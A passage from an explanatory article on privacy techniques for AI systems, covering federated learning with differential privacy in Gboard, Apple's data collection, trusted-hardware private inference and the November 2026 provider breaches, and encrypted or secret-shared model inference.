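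With more phones, each pair shares its own mask. Say phones A, B and C hold 5, 7 and 4, and the masks are 100 for A and B, 30 for A and C, and 20 for B and C. A sends 5 + 100 + 30 = 135, B sends 7 − 100 + 20 = −73, and C should send 4 − 30 − 20 = −46. The total is 16. But if C loses its connection before sending anything, the server is left with 62, which is the sum of A's and B's values, 12, plus 50 from the masks they share with C.

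The usual solution is for each phone to split the secret behind its masks into pieces and give them to the other phones in advance. If C drops out, enough of the others send in their pieces for the server to reconstruct C's masks and subtract the 50. But if C was only slow, the server could then unmask its late message. Each phone therefore adds a second mask of its own, also split into pieces. The other phones help remove the shared masks of a phone that dropped out, or the personal mask of one that didn't, but never both for the same phone.

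Xu and colleagues assume that the server is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but its operator may study everything it receives. A dishonest operator could group one real phone with thousands of fake ones and subtract the fakes' updates from the sum to get the real one's. Unless the phones check with each other, the operator could also tell some of them that C had dropped out and others that C hadn't, and so collect the pieces of both masks. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who work on Google's system, acknowledge in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that phone owners had no way to verify what its server was running. Owners could inspect only the software on the phone, and even that took substantial effort.

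### Where to add the noise

Even an honestly computed sum can expose someone's data. If only one phone in the group has text containing a rare surname, the sum for that surname's input weights is that phone's update. The finished model may also memorize some of its training data. DP limits both risks, and in federated learning it can protect all the training data on a device rather than one sequence of text. Each phone clips its update to a maximum length, and the server adds noise to the sum before using it to change the model.

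DP-SGD's usual privacy guarantee relies on random batches, but a server can't pick phones at random when most are in use or away from a charger. Google instead used DP-FTRL, which doesn't need random sampling but gives a stronger guarantee when each phone takes part rarely and at long intervals, so a timer kept each phone out of training for two to six days after it took part.

In this arrangement, known as central DP, the server sees the exact sum before adding the noise, so users have to trust whoever runs it. In local DP, each phone adds noise to its own report before sending it, like the participants in the drug survey who flipped coins. That protects users even from the server, but the result is much noisier. If each of 6,500 phones adds as much noise as the server would have added to the sum, the noise in the total is about 81 (√6,500) times as large.

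Distributed differential privacy is a compromise in which each phone adds a small amount of noise, too little to protect its data alone. Secure aggregation ensures that the server can read only the total, which contains enough noise to protect each user. The guarantee fails if the operator bypasses the aggregation.

An ε for local noise therefore can't be compared directly with one for central noise. When Google looks for new words to add to Gboard's vocabulary, each phone's report has a local ε of 10, according to Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. The ε is 0.32 for someone who sees only the combined results. An ε of 10 allows the probability of a given result to change by a factor of about 22,000, compared with 1.4 for an ε of 0.32. Both values apply to a single word, and a user can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days.

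### Google's keyboard models

Google states Gboard's guarantees in zCDP, a version of DP with one number, ρ (rho), where smaller is again stronger. For any δ, a simple formula converts it:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With ρ = 0.25, the formula gives an ε of 5.0 for a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.6 for a δ of 10⁻⁵. The table uses the formula with the stricter δ, 10⁻¹⁰. More exact methods give somewhat lower values of ε. The unit of privacy is a device, so one person's phone and tablet count separately. Accuracy is how often the model's suggestion matched the word the user ended up with, compared with the model it replaced.

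| Next-word model | Estimated devices (millions) | ρ | ε | Change in accuracy | Model it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.2 | 0.48 | 7.1 | +12.5% | Older type, based on counting word sequences |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 | 1.86 | 14.9 | +7.8% | Same older type |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 | 0.45 | 6.9 | +0.3% | Neural network without DP |
| US English | 13 | 1.31 | 12.3 | +0.1% | Neural network without DP |
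| US English, with secure aggregation | 15 | 0.25 | 5.0 | +0.2% | Neural network without DP |

The large gains for German and for Portuguese in Portugal come mostly from replacing an outdated kind of model, so they don't show how much DP worsens a model. The other three rows are a better test, and they suggest that DP made the models very little worse, though US English users picked the suggestions slightly less often than before (by 0.3–0.4%). The new models also had the advantage of being pretrained by Google on public web pages, and the guarantee doesn't cover the people on those pages.

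ε was lower for US English because that model trained for half as many rounds as the other model, and no phone took part more than twice, compared with up to seven times. Secure aggregation did not cause the reduction in ε. Portugal has the weakest guarantee because it has so few devices that each one had to take part more often.

For the models that re-rank candidate words as someone types, ε was between 5.13 and 9.56, and users typed 0.3–0.8% faster. These privacy figures exclude the privacy loss from trying out different settings. Google has since required DP for every new neural language model in Gboard, and Ted lists more recent next-word models with a ρ between 0.014 and 0.15. The strongest of these guarantees has an ε of 0.69 at a δ of 10⁻⁵.

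Some deployments are weaker and less well documented. Google has also used federated learning with distributed DP to improve text selection on Android, but Ted notes that Google gave ε only as "in the hundreds" and didn't specify the unit of privacy. An ε that high is too high to guarantee anything useful.

### What training on phones costs

Training a model on phones is slow and unreliable. Daly and colleagues report that a Japanese keyboard model needed 38 days for 3,000 rounds, and Xu and colleagues found secure aggregation "notably slower" still. Each phone has to download the model, train it and upload an update as large as the model, which limits how big the model can be. The Gboard models had 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, compared with a billion for VaultGemma, which is itself a small model.

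The phones that take part aren't a representative sample of users either. During those 38 days, 35.5 million devices were available at some point, but only 8.5 million (24%) contributed. Of the other 27 million, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. Phones were more likely to contribute if they were often charging, or if they charged when few others did. If people with older phones or irregular Wi-Fi write differently, the model learns less about how they write.

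Debugging is harder than in ordinary training because engineers can't look at the training text. When Google tried adjusting the clipping length automatically, the German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. Google's engineers couldn't open the batches to look for the cause, so they had to rely on simulations with public data and then on tests with users.

### From phones to protected servers

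Google responded to these problems by moving the training off the phone. In the system Daly and colleagues describe, each phone encrypts its training text and uploads it to Google. Only a program that Google has published in a public log can decrypt the text, and only inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to block access even by the machine's owner. The program trains the model and adds noise to any results it releases. In the 2023 white paper *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues had already predicted a larger role for such hardware.

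For the Japanese model, the new system collected text from 17.8 million devices in about six days and used all of it. Having the data in one place also improves the privacy guarantee, because the program can space out each device's contributions evenly. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, each device took part at most three times, compared with up to eight in the old system. The new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 to reach a ρ of 0.232, while the old one would have needed 9.54.

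Google then tested a new English model on groups of 3.5 million devices. Its ρ was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in use. By the formula above, this lowers ε from about 8.3 to 4.7. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

The system has trained models of up to 10 million weights so far, and larger ones may need protected graphics chips. Google is also exploring using it to make synthetic data, which could then train models of any size. The main new risk is that the raw text is now on Google's servers, so someone who broke the new hardware's security could get the text itself, rather than the updates they would get by breaking the old system's secure aggregation. The decryption keys expire, but Daly and colleagues describe that limit as "best-effort" and acknowledge that current hardware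 of this kind has known security weaknesses.

### Apple's usage signals

Apple has long relied on noise added on users' devices. Ted calculates that its system for discovering new words allows an ε of 16 per user per day, and its count of popular emoji an ε of 4. The actual protection is probably stronger, because Apple also removes identifiers from the reports and mixes the reports together.

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) explains how Apple extended this approach to its AI features, for users who have agreed to share device analytics. To learn what people request from its custom emoji generator, Apple polls randomly chosen devices on whether they have seen a certain phrase, such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Some of the answers are deliberately random. Apple says it can discover a phrase only if hundreds of people use it.

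Polling doesn't work for whole emails, since hardly any two are the same. Apple uses synthetic data for those:

1. A language model writes many invented emails on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis.
2. Apple converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices.
3. Each device computes embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the invented email that is closest to them.
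4. The device reports its choice with noise, and Apple learns which invented emails are the most popular overall.
5. Apple can write variations on the popular ones, for instance with soccer instead of tennis, and repeat the process.

The real emails stay on the device, and Apple gets realistic text for training or testing its models. Apple gives no ε for either method, and its user notice of September 2026, *Apple Intelligence & Privacy*, mentions only "privacy-preserving techniques". Outsiders can't tell how strong the protection is, or enter it properly in a public registry such as OpenDP's, without knowing the ε, the unit of privacy and any limit on how often Apple polls a device.

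Apple has also begun asking users for their actual data to train its foundation models, the large models behind its AI features. Its training-data statement of January 2026 said that it did not use people's private data or interactions for this. After late August, Apple added an exception for users who opt in, according to MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that since September, people who turn on the new Siri have had to choose between "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". Apple already collected the same kind of recordings and transcripts to improve Siri and dictation, but it can now also train its foundation models on what users share this way.

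This data leaves the phone with no noise added. Under Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 2026, Apple may keep it for up to two years, or longer if a person has reviewed it. Apple links it to a random identifier, which changes several times an hour, rather than to the user's account, but a reviewer may see the names of the user's contacts.

### "It never leaves your device"

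In federated learning, the text can stay on a user's device, but the updates computed from it go to a server, and the model trained on those updates goes to other users. Companies often present data as private because it never leaves the device, which can mislead users even when it is true of their text. Only two of the more than twenty Gboard models that Xu and colleagues describe used secure aggregation. For the others, Google's server received each phone's update separately, although the software didn't need to store it. Without DP, a model could also memorize a phone number from one person's messages and suggest it to somebody else.

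Google's new system sends users' text off the device, but the finished model reveals less about each user than before, and outsiders can check the program that processes the text. Whether that is a good trade depends on how far the hardware can be trusted.

The claim also covers only the keyboard's use of the text for training. A keyboard can train on the sentence about chemotherapy without sending it off the phone, but if the user is typing into a chatbot, the chatbot app sends that sentence to the chatbot's operator.

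## Serving models inside hardware the operator cannot read

A chatbot's operator can run its model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of protected hardware Google now uses to train keyboard models. The hardware isolates the program and encrypts its memory, so the chatbot can answer a user's question about chemotherapy without the operator being able to read it. Serving a model is also called inference, so the industry calls this private inference.

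The server has to decrypt a prompt sent with ordinary encryption, such as TLS, before the model can process it, because the model does arithmetic on the tokens and would produce gibberish if they were still encrypted this way. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the decrypted prompt is then readable in memory by the host's operating system, the software that divides the machine among customers, and anyone with administrator rights.

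### What happened to two million planted secrets

Most operators address this gap by promising not to keep or misuse what they can read. The best evidence so far of how such promises fail is the Dragos test with fake secrets, which Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach. During a few short windows in late October, an attacker took every request that Moore's team sent to one provider, including a couple of hundred of the planted cloud keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. According to Dragos, the attacker almost certainly also copied the real customers' requests that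 arrived at the same time.

Some of the stolen requests carried a flag for zero data retention (ZDR), a promise that limits what the operator keeps. An intruder can still copy a request as it passes, and Moore wrote that such a flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace where resellers compete on price, some sellers turned on logging and collected the traffic they handled. One routing service sent part of its traffic to that marketplace without telling its customers. Systems at a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection".

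An opened link doesn't prove that a person read the prompt. The Chinese developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including ZDR ones, and opened some of them automatically. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax has since disabled this behavior where it found it, and saw no sign that prompts had reached third parties. But in another case, somebody posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after the team had sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

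OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three of them and withdrew zero-data-retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers had flagged only some of these and that OpenRouter cut the rest as a precaution. Dragos found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

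The test cannot measure what share of ordinary prompts leak, but it shows that a customer can choose the right privacy setting and still be unable to tell whether anyone follows it. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to let customers check.

### A protected request, step by step

Providers differ in the details, but a protected request usually goes like this:

1. **The machine starts known code.** As the protected environment starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that changes completely if anybody changes even one character of the software.
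2. **The software creates a pair of keys.** Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays in the protected memory.
3. **The hardware signs an attestation.** The user's device sends a random number. The hardware returns a statement containing that number, the fingerprint and the public key, signed with a secret that the manufacturer put in the chip. The random number shows that the statement is new and not a recording of an old one.
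4. **The device checks the statement.** It verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of those it accepts. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
5. **The device encrypts the prompt** with the public key. Gateways and the operator's other servers can pass the message on but can't read it.
6. **The protected machine decrypts the prompt** and hands it to the program that runs the model.
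7. **The machine encrypts the answer** with a key that the user's device supplied, and the device decrypts it.

Step 4 has to happen on the user's side. If the operator's website just displays a green padlock and "verified TEE", the user still has to trust the operator. Phala's *Private Inference*, a provider's description of its own service, describes a check that happens before any of the prompt leaves the client, and an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment instead of at the machine that distributes incoming traffic. Where the connection ends matters because the attacker in Dragos's largest breach seems to have been at the point where traffic enters.

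Language models run mainly on graphics chips (GPUs) or other accelerators, so protecting only the main processor isn't enough. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, describes two approaches: using an accelerator with built-in protection, or extending the main processor's protected environment to the accelerator. The paper aims to keep the model secret as well as the data. A developer that rents computers wants to hide its model's weights from the cloud host, and a hospital using the model wants to hide its patients' notes from both the developer and the host. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) also presents trusted execution environments (TEEs) as a way to meet the needs of both the data owner and the model owner with the same hardware.

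### Source code, reproducible builds and public logs

A fingerprint is a string of characters. Matching fingerprints show that two machines run the same program, but not whether that program writes every prompt to a file.

Outsiders can read public source code to see what a program does. But the computer runs a file compiled from source code, and the fingerprint belongs to that file. An operator could publish harmless source code and run a file compiled from different code.

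A reproducible build closes this gap. The operator publishes build instructions exact enough that anyone who follows them gets the same file, bit for bit. An outsider can then read the code, compile it, compute the file's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the attestation. If the two match, the machine started the code that the outsider read.

An operator could still run the published program for nearly everyone and a slightly different one, with an equally genuine attestation, for a single journalist. A public log of program fingerprints, which the operator can add to but not delete from, guards against this. If users' devices refuse any machine running a program whose fingerprint isn't in the log, the operator can't use a special version without leaving public evidence of it. Miller (2026) notes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that investigators can also use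 the log after an incident to look up what ran on a certain day.

Code inside a TEE may also be designed to send information out. For example, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automatic misuse checks that report the type of suspicious activity, but not the text, to the company. An outsider needs to see the code to confirm that such a check reports nothing more.

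### What outsiders can verify in the main systems

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple promised to publish the software image, or compiled code, of every version it deploys, and its devices send data only to servers that attest to running published software. Willison (2024) considered this the most impressive part of the design. Researchers can inspect the code that actually runs, but they have to work out what it does from the machine instructions.

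Apple also requires "non-targetability", meaning that an attacker shouldn't be able to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server. The security firm Trail of Bits praised this idea in *PCC* (2024) but pointed out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, so the company that makes the chip and writes the software also signs the statement about the software. If Apple chose or was forced to sign a false statement, a user's phone couldn't detect it.

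Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company has extended the system to Google's data centers, using Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and a Google security chip. Attestation of any component that could leak users' data if compromised relies on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. Attestations may therefore be harder to forge than in the original system, although Apple still decides which software its devices accept. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview and promised to publish the binaries (the compiled programs) for this version too.

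Google has its own system, Private AI Compute. Its privacy assurances are hard for outsiders to verify, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that proposes an open alternative for ordinary TEE hardware.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, added TEEs to its Model Vault service in September 2026. Each customer gets a separate copy of the model, running on Intel or AMD processors paired with Nvidia GPUs. Cohere told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report on the hardware, software and security policies, and that Intel's attestation service checks the machine against approved values at startup. Kerner found it unclear whether the full verification happens only at startup or for every request. The timing matters because a report that arrives with the answer is too late to protect the prompt. Cohere plans to open its serving software to auditors but hadn't done so at launch. Until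 it does, a customer can confirm that the approved program is running but has to rely on Cohere's account of what it does.

OpenAI presented Private Inference in September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of business customers in November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes the hardware as independently verifiable and hasn't set a date for general release. The test doesn't include ordinary ChatGPT users.

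| System | What outsiders can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute on Apple's chips | The compiled software of every version in service | Apple's hardware and attestation keys |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | The compiled software, as Apple publishes it, and a ledger of the hardware | Apple's choice of software, and that the hardware makers don't all fail together |
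| Google's Private AI Compute | Little, according to *OpenPcc* | Google's account of the system |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Attestation reports on hardware, software and policies | Cohere's description of its serving software |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Attestations, for the customers in the test | OpenAI's account of the system, for everyone else |
| NEAR AI Cloud | Source code, deployment settings and attestations | The chipmakers, and that somebody has read the code carefully |

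NEAR AI is much smaller than the other companies in the table, and it lets outsiders check the most. It was also one of the providers that attackers broke into in November.

### Speed and price

TEEs slow a model down mainly because the machine has to encrypt everything that passes between the processor and the GPU. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries and almost none for large models with long texts, where most of the time goes to arithmetic inside the GPU. Some of these researchers worked for Phala, which sells private inference, and they tested a single generation of chips. Computing on encrypted data, which would hide the prompt from the hardware as well, is far slower. *OpenPcc* mentions a system that generates about 0.2 tokens per second.

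Prices suggest that the extra cost is modest. Cohere charges Model Vault customers nothing extra for the protected version. Tinfoil, which runs openly available models in TEEs, sells private chat for $20 a month. OpenAI hasn't published a price, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026). Supply may be a bigger obstacle than cost, since OpenAI says it is still building the protected computing capacity it needs for a wider release.

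Customers can also run an open model on their own computer, without an operator. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, and Dragos advises most teams to consider it only for their most sensitive work.

### Ways to fool the check

An attestation identifies the software but not necessarily the machine at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard encryption for web traffic. An attacker can divert a connection so that the user's device verifies a legitimate server and then encrypts its data for a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected products include the system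 Meta uses for private AI features in WhatsApp.

A device would be harder to divert if it could also check which machines belong to the service. Apple's hardware ledger might help with this check, though Apple presents it as a defense against supply-chain tampering.

Someone with physical access to the hardware can attack the TEE itself. In 2025, two research projects, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, defeated Intel's and AMD's protections with cheap equipment attached to a server's memory. Both chipmakers replied that these products are not designed to stop physical attacks.

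In September 2026, researchers from three European universities and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack that also works on current servers. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to insert a circuit board that costs under $200 to build. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team read a protected program's memory on an Intel system, though only in the system's default mode. They also overwrote the startup fingerprint, so that a machine under their control could pass as a trusted one.

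Few outside attackers could manage this, but the cloud host could, since it controls the server's software and owns the building. The host is also one of the parties a TEE is supposed to shut out. The chipmakers' reply is a reasonable description of their products, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody at the data center can read a prompt. Users of such a service still rely on the host to guard its machines. As *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out, they also rely on the chipmaker, the network operators and any misuse monitoring.

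### Phala, NEAR AI and Venice

Each of the problems in November 2026 came from a weakness in software or in how a company had set up its service, and none required a circuit board to exploit.

Phala serves models only in TEEs. Miller, who has audited several such services as a volunteer, reports that Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed, though OpenRouter hadn't named them by December 1. The attacker first got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE, and the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft.

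In May, amiller's *Is private inference real yet?* had already given Phala's service the lowest rating because every Phala model started from a development version of the software that let the operator log in. The attacker may not have used that opening, but anyone who compared the attestations with the published code could have seen it. A device that checked only that the TEE was genuine would still have sent its prompts.

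According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs NEAR AI's models, to run their own code inside the company's trusted execution environment (TEE). On November 8, the attacker could have read any request that the server was processing, including those in confidential mode. Miller adds that NEAR AI had left an administrative function of SGLang without a password, and that a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, made the function reachable from outside.

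The attacker moved from that server to other systems and took the account details of about 100 users, as well as chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that weren't running in a TEE. NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and contacted the people whose accounts or agents it knew were affected. It hasn't said whether it also told people whose requests passed through the server that day, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026). The browser maker Brave runs some of its Leo assistant's chats on NEAR AI's protected servers, and NEAR AI hasn't said whether the breached server handled any of those chats.

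The attestation probably did not change after the break-in, because the hardware takes the software's fingerprint at startup and the attacker's code arrived later, through a vulnerability already in the approved software.

Apple's design for Google Cloud includes some defenses against this kind of attack. A separate process handles incoming data first, the keys are in another protected environment that outside data can't reach, and the system replaces the shared model-serving software after a short time. An attacker who took over the model server could still read the requests on it, but perhaps only briefly.

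Venice resells access to models in other companies' TEEs and advertises end-to-end encryption, meaning that only the user and the protected machine can read a message. In November, a researcher called KTibow reported that the key for encrypting the answer travels in an unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time. A Venice employee, or anyone who broke into its servers, could substitute their own key and read the answers. In the insurance appeal, the answer alone would reveal the diagnosis, because the finished letter repeats it. Miller describes the flaw as something that someone could exploit and doesn't report that anyone has.

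### Who reads the code

An attestation can prove which code a machine started, provided that the hardware is sound and the device has reached the right machine. People still have to read the code to judge whether it is safe, and in these cases the readers were mostly volunteers.

Reviewers came close to catching the problem at NEAR AI. The company teemoon, which makes an app for the service, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software releases since July. In August it flagged that the administrative functions had no password, and in September it noted that only NEAR AI's own software kept outside requests from reaching them. But it missed both of the flaws that the attacker combined. In four volunteer reviews of Venice since March, including one by Miller, the reviewers had looked at the code with the misplaced key and hadn't noticed the problem.

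Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these three services, a 2025 review of a component they share. Miller also knows of no private inference provider that pays outsiders for finding flaws in its software. Apple does, and says it will give researchers access to working servers on Google Cloud as well.

Secret code would not necessarily have made NEAR AI safer. Secrecy about its settings might have delayed the attack, but it would not have removed the flaw the attacker needed, which was in a widely used program. Publishing the code gave teemoon a chance to warn the company three months before the attack, and it let outsiders work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Customers of a closed service get neither benefit, and would learn of a similar flaw only if the operator found it and told them.

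## Computing on encrypted or divided data

A TEE has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it, so the attacker who got inside NEAR AI's protected server could read requests there. Two other methods let a server run a model on a prompt without decrypting it, and neither needs trusted hardware. In homomorphic encryption, the server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers. In multiparty computation, several computers each work on a piece of the data that reveals nothing by itself.

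### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, only the user's device has the key for decrypting. A toy version shows how a server can still compute. Suppose the secret key is 10,007:

1. To encrypt the number 3, the device adds a random multiple of 10, say 20, and a random multiple of the key, say 5 × 10,007. The result is 50,058. It encrypts the number 2 the same way, as 2 + 10 + 8 × 10,007 = 80,068.
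2. The server adds the two encrypted numbers and gets 130,126. It can also multiply them and get 4,008,043,944.
3. The device divides each result by 10,007, takes the remainder, and keeps its last digit. The remainders are 35 and 276, so the answers are 5 and 6, the correct sum and product.

The random multiples of 10 are noise, and the noise grows with every operation. If the server multiplied the product by itself, the remainder should be 276 × 276 = 76,176. But that is more than the key, so the device would get a remainder of 6,127 and read the last digit as 7, although 6 × 6 ends in 6. To prevent such errors, the server has to reduce the noise from time to time without decrypting anything. This step, called bootstrapping, is slow.

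Real systems use much longer keys and more complicated mathematics. Most systems for language models use CKKS, which packs many numbers into one encrypted block and gives slightly inexact results. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a block holds 32,768 numbers and allows 13 multiplications in a row before it needs bootstrapping. Bootstrapping still took about 59% of the computing time.

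### Splitting a number between servers

Multiparty computation hides a number by splitting it into random shares. To hide 12, the user's device can send 40 to one server and −28 to another. If the model multiplies this number by a weight of 3, each server multiplies its own share by 3, and the results are 120 and −84. The device adds these and gets 36, which is 3 × 12. As in secure aggregation, the arithmetic has to wrap around like a clock so that a single share reveals nothing about the number.

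Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder, because each server has only part of both. The usual solution uses random numbers that somebody prepared in advance. Suppose the servers want to multiply 12 by 5, and they also hold shares of the random numbers 7 and 3 and of their product, 21. They reveal only the differences, 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2, which say nothing about 12 and 5 to anyone who doesn't know the random numbers. The product is then

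21 + (5 × 3) + (2 × 7) + (5 × 2) = 60

Each server can compute its share of this sum, because it only has to multiply its shares of 3 and 7 by numbers both servers now know. But the servers had to exchange messages, and they need fresh random numbers for the next multiplication.

The method fails if the servers collude, since anyone with both shares can add 40 and −28. A court that could order both companies to hand over their shares could also combine them. In some systems the user's device is one of the two parties, which removes the risk of collusion but requires the device to do much of the work. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use encryption, secret shares or both. For 55 of them, the privacy guarantee holds only if the participants follow the protocol, though they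 may study everything they receive.

### The parts of a model that resist

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is linear, which means multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results. Both methods handle this fairly well. Between these steps, however, the model uses functions that are not linear:

- Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It requires exponentials and division.
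- Activation functions decide how strongly a signal passes on to the next step. A simple one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.
- Normalization keeps numbers within a steady range by dividing them by their typical size, which requires a square root.

The servers can't apply such a function to their shares separately. ReLU, for example, should leave 12 unchanged, but applied to shares of 40 and −28 it gives 40 and 0, which add up to 40. The servers instead have to work out together whether the hidden number is negative, which takes several rounds of messages. With homomorphic encryption, the server can only add and multiply, so it can't compare numbers, divide or take a square root directly.

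Das and colleagues conclude that cryptography shifts most of the work of serving a model from matrix multiplication to the nonlinear functions. Newer homomorphic systems fit this pattern less well. In Themis, an open-source system by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), linear steps took about half the time for a typical layer and bootstrapping took about a fifth. The nonlinear functions cause some of that bootstrapping because they need many multiplications in a row.

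### What approximation does to accuracy

A homomorphic system replaces each nonlinear function with a polynomial, which needs only addition and multiplication. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 approximates the exponential eˣ. At x = 1 it gives 2.67 instead of 2.72, which may be good enough, but at x = −5 it gives −12.3 instead of 0.007, so a softmax built on it could produce negative probabilities.

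Developers therefore run the model on sample texts to find the range of inputs each function receives, then choose a polynomial that fits well over that range. A wider range or a smaller error requires more terms, and so more multiplications and bootstrapping. *PowerSoftmax* (Zimerman, Adir and colleagues, 2024) describes replacing the difficult functions with easier ones before training the model instead.

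A poor approximation can ruin a model. Yu and colleagues tested the softmax approximations of three earlier systems on the range of inputs found in Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The worst had a typical error far above 1, even though correct outputs never exceed 1. With the best, the model kept its quality. It was 71.57% accurate at judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, compared with 71.32% for the original, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 8.83 in both versions.

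Fan and colleagues found that polynomials raised the same model's perplexity slightly, from 12.67 to 12.79, on a test of only 1,016 tokens. They ran this test without encryption, and the paper's results table has a placeholder where the encrypted model's perplexity should be. They also caution that some prompts may produce numbers outside the range they measured, so the loss could be larger on unusual prompts than the average suggests. Good perplexity also doesn't guarantee that a model still gets its facts right, as the GPT-J experiments with differential privacy showed.

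### Seconds and gigabytes per token

The table shows how long some recent systems take to generate one token. Das and colleagues collected the first three figures. For the fourth, Yu and colleagues timed each part of the model separately and added up the times. The last comes from *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026).

| System | Method | Weights in the model | Time per token | Data exchanged |
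|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (2024) | Two parties, plus a dealer that prepares random keys | 7–13 billion | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB per token, plus 255–419 GB of keys per query |
| PUMA (2023) | Three servers | 7 billion | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB per token |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Two parties, with homomorphic encryption for some steps | 7 billion | About 8–14 minutes, depending on the source | 5.6 GB per token |
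| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | 8 billion | 97 seconds | Encrypted inputs and outputs |
| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic encryption | 124 million | 544 seconds | Encrypted prompt and answer |

A 300-token insurance appeal would take about eight hours with Yu and colleagues' system. With BumbleBee, the two parties would exchange about 1.7 terabytes of data for the same appeal. TEEs, by comparison, slow most queries only slightly.

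Kanpak and Unat's system is slow partly because the server also chooses each token under encryption. Other homomorphic systems send the encrypted scores to the user's device, which decrypts them, picks the next token and sends it back encrypted. This saves the server a lot of work but requires a round trip for every token.

The systems in the table can't be ranked by their times because SIGMA's, for instance, leaves out the preparation of its keys, and PUMA's assumes a very fast local network. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among their 62 systems. They also found that the largest model in a fully protected system had stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, while public models had passed a trillion. They estimate that a model with 70 billion weights would take between two minutes and several hours per token, compared with tens of milliseconds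 without encryption.

Encrypting only the sensitive words of a prompt helps only to a limited extent. A language model relates every token to the others, and *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) points out that any value the model computes from a public token and an encrypted one must also be encrypted. Homomorphic encryption is more practical for much smaller models. Google has shown it working for content recommendations and credit card fraud detection, using a single-threaded program on an ordinary processor.

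### Giving the server only the linear part

A user's device could also do the nonlinear steps itself and send the server only the linear ones. For the server to multiply 12 by 3 without seeing the 12, the device adds a random mask of 100 and sends 112. The server returns 336, and the device subtracts 3 × 100 to get 36.

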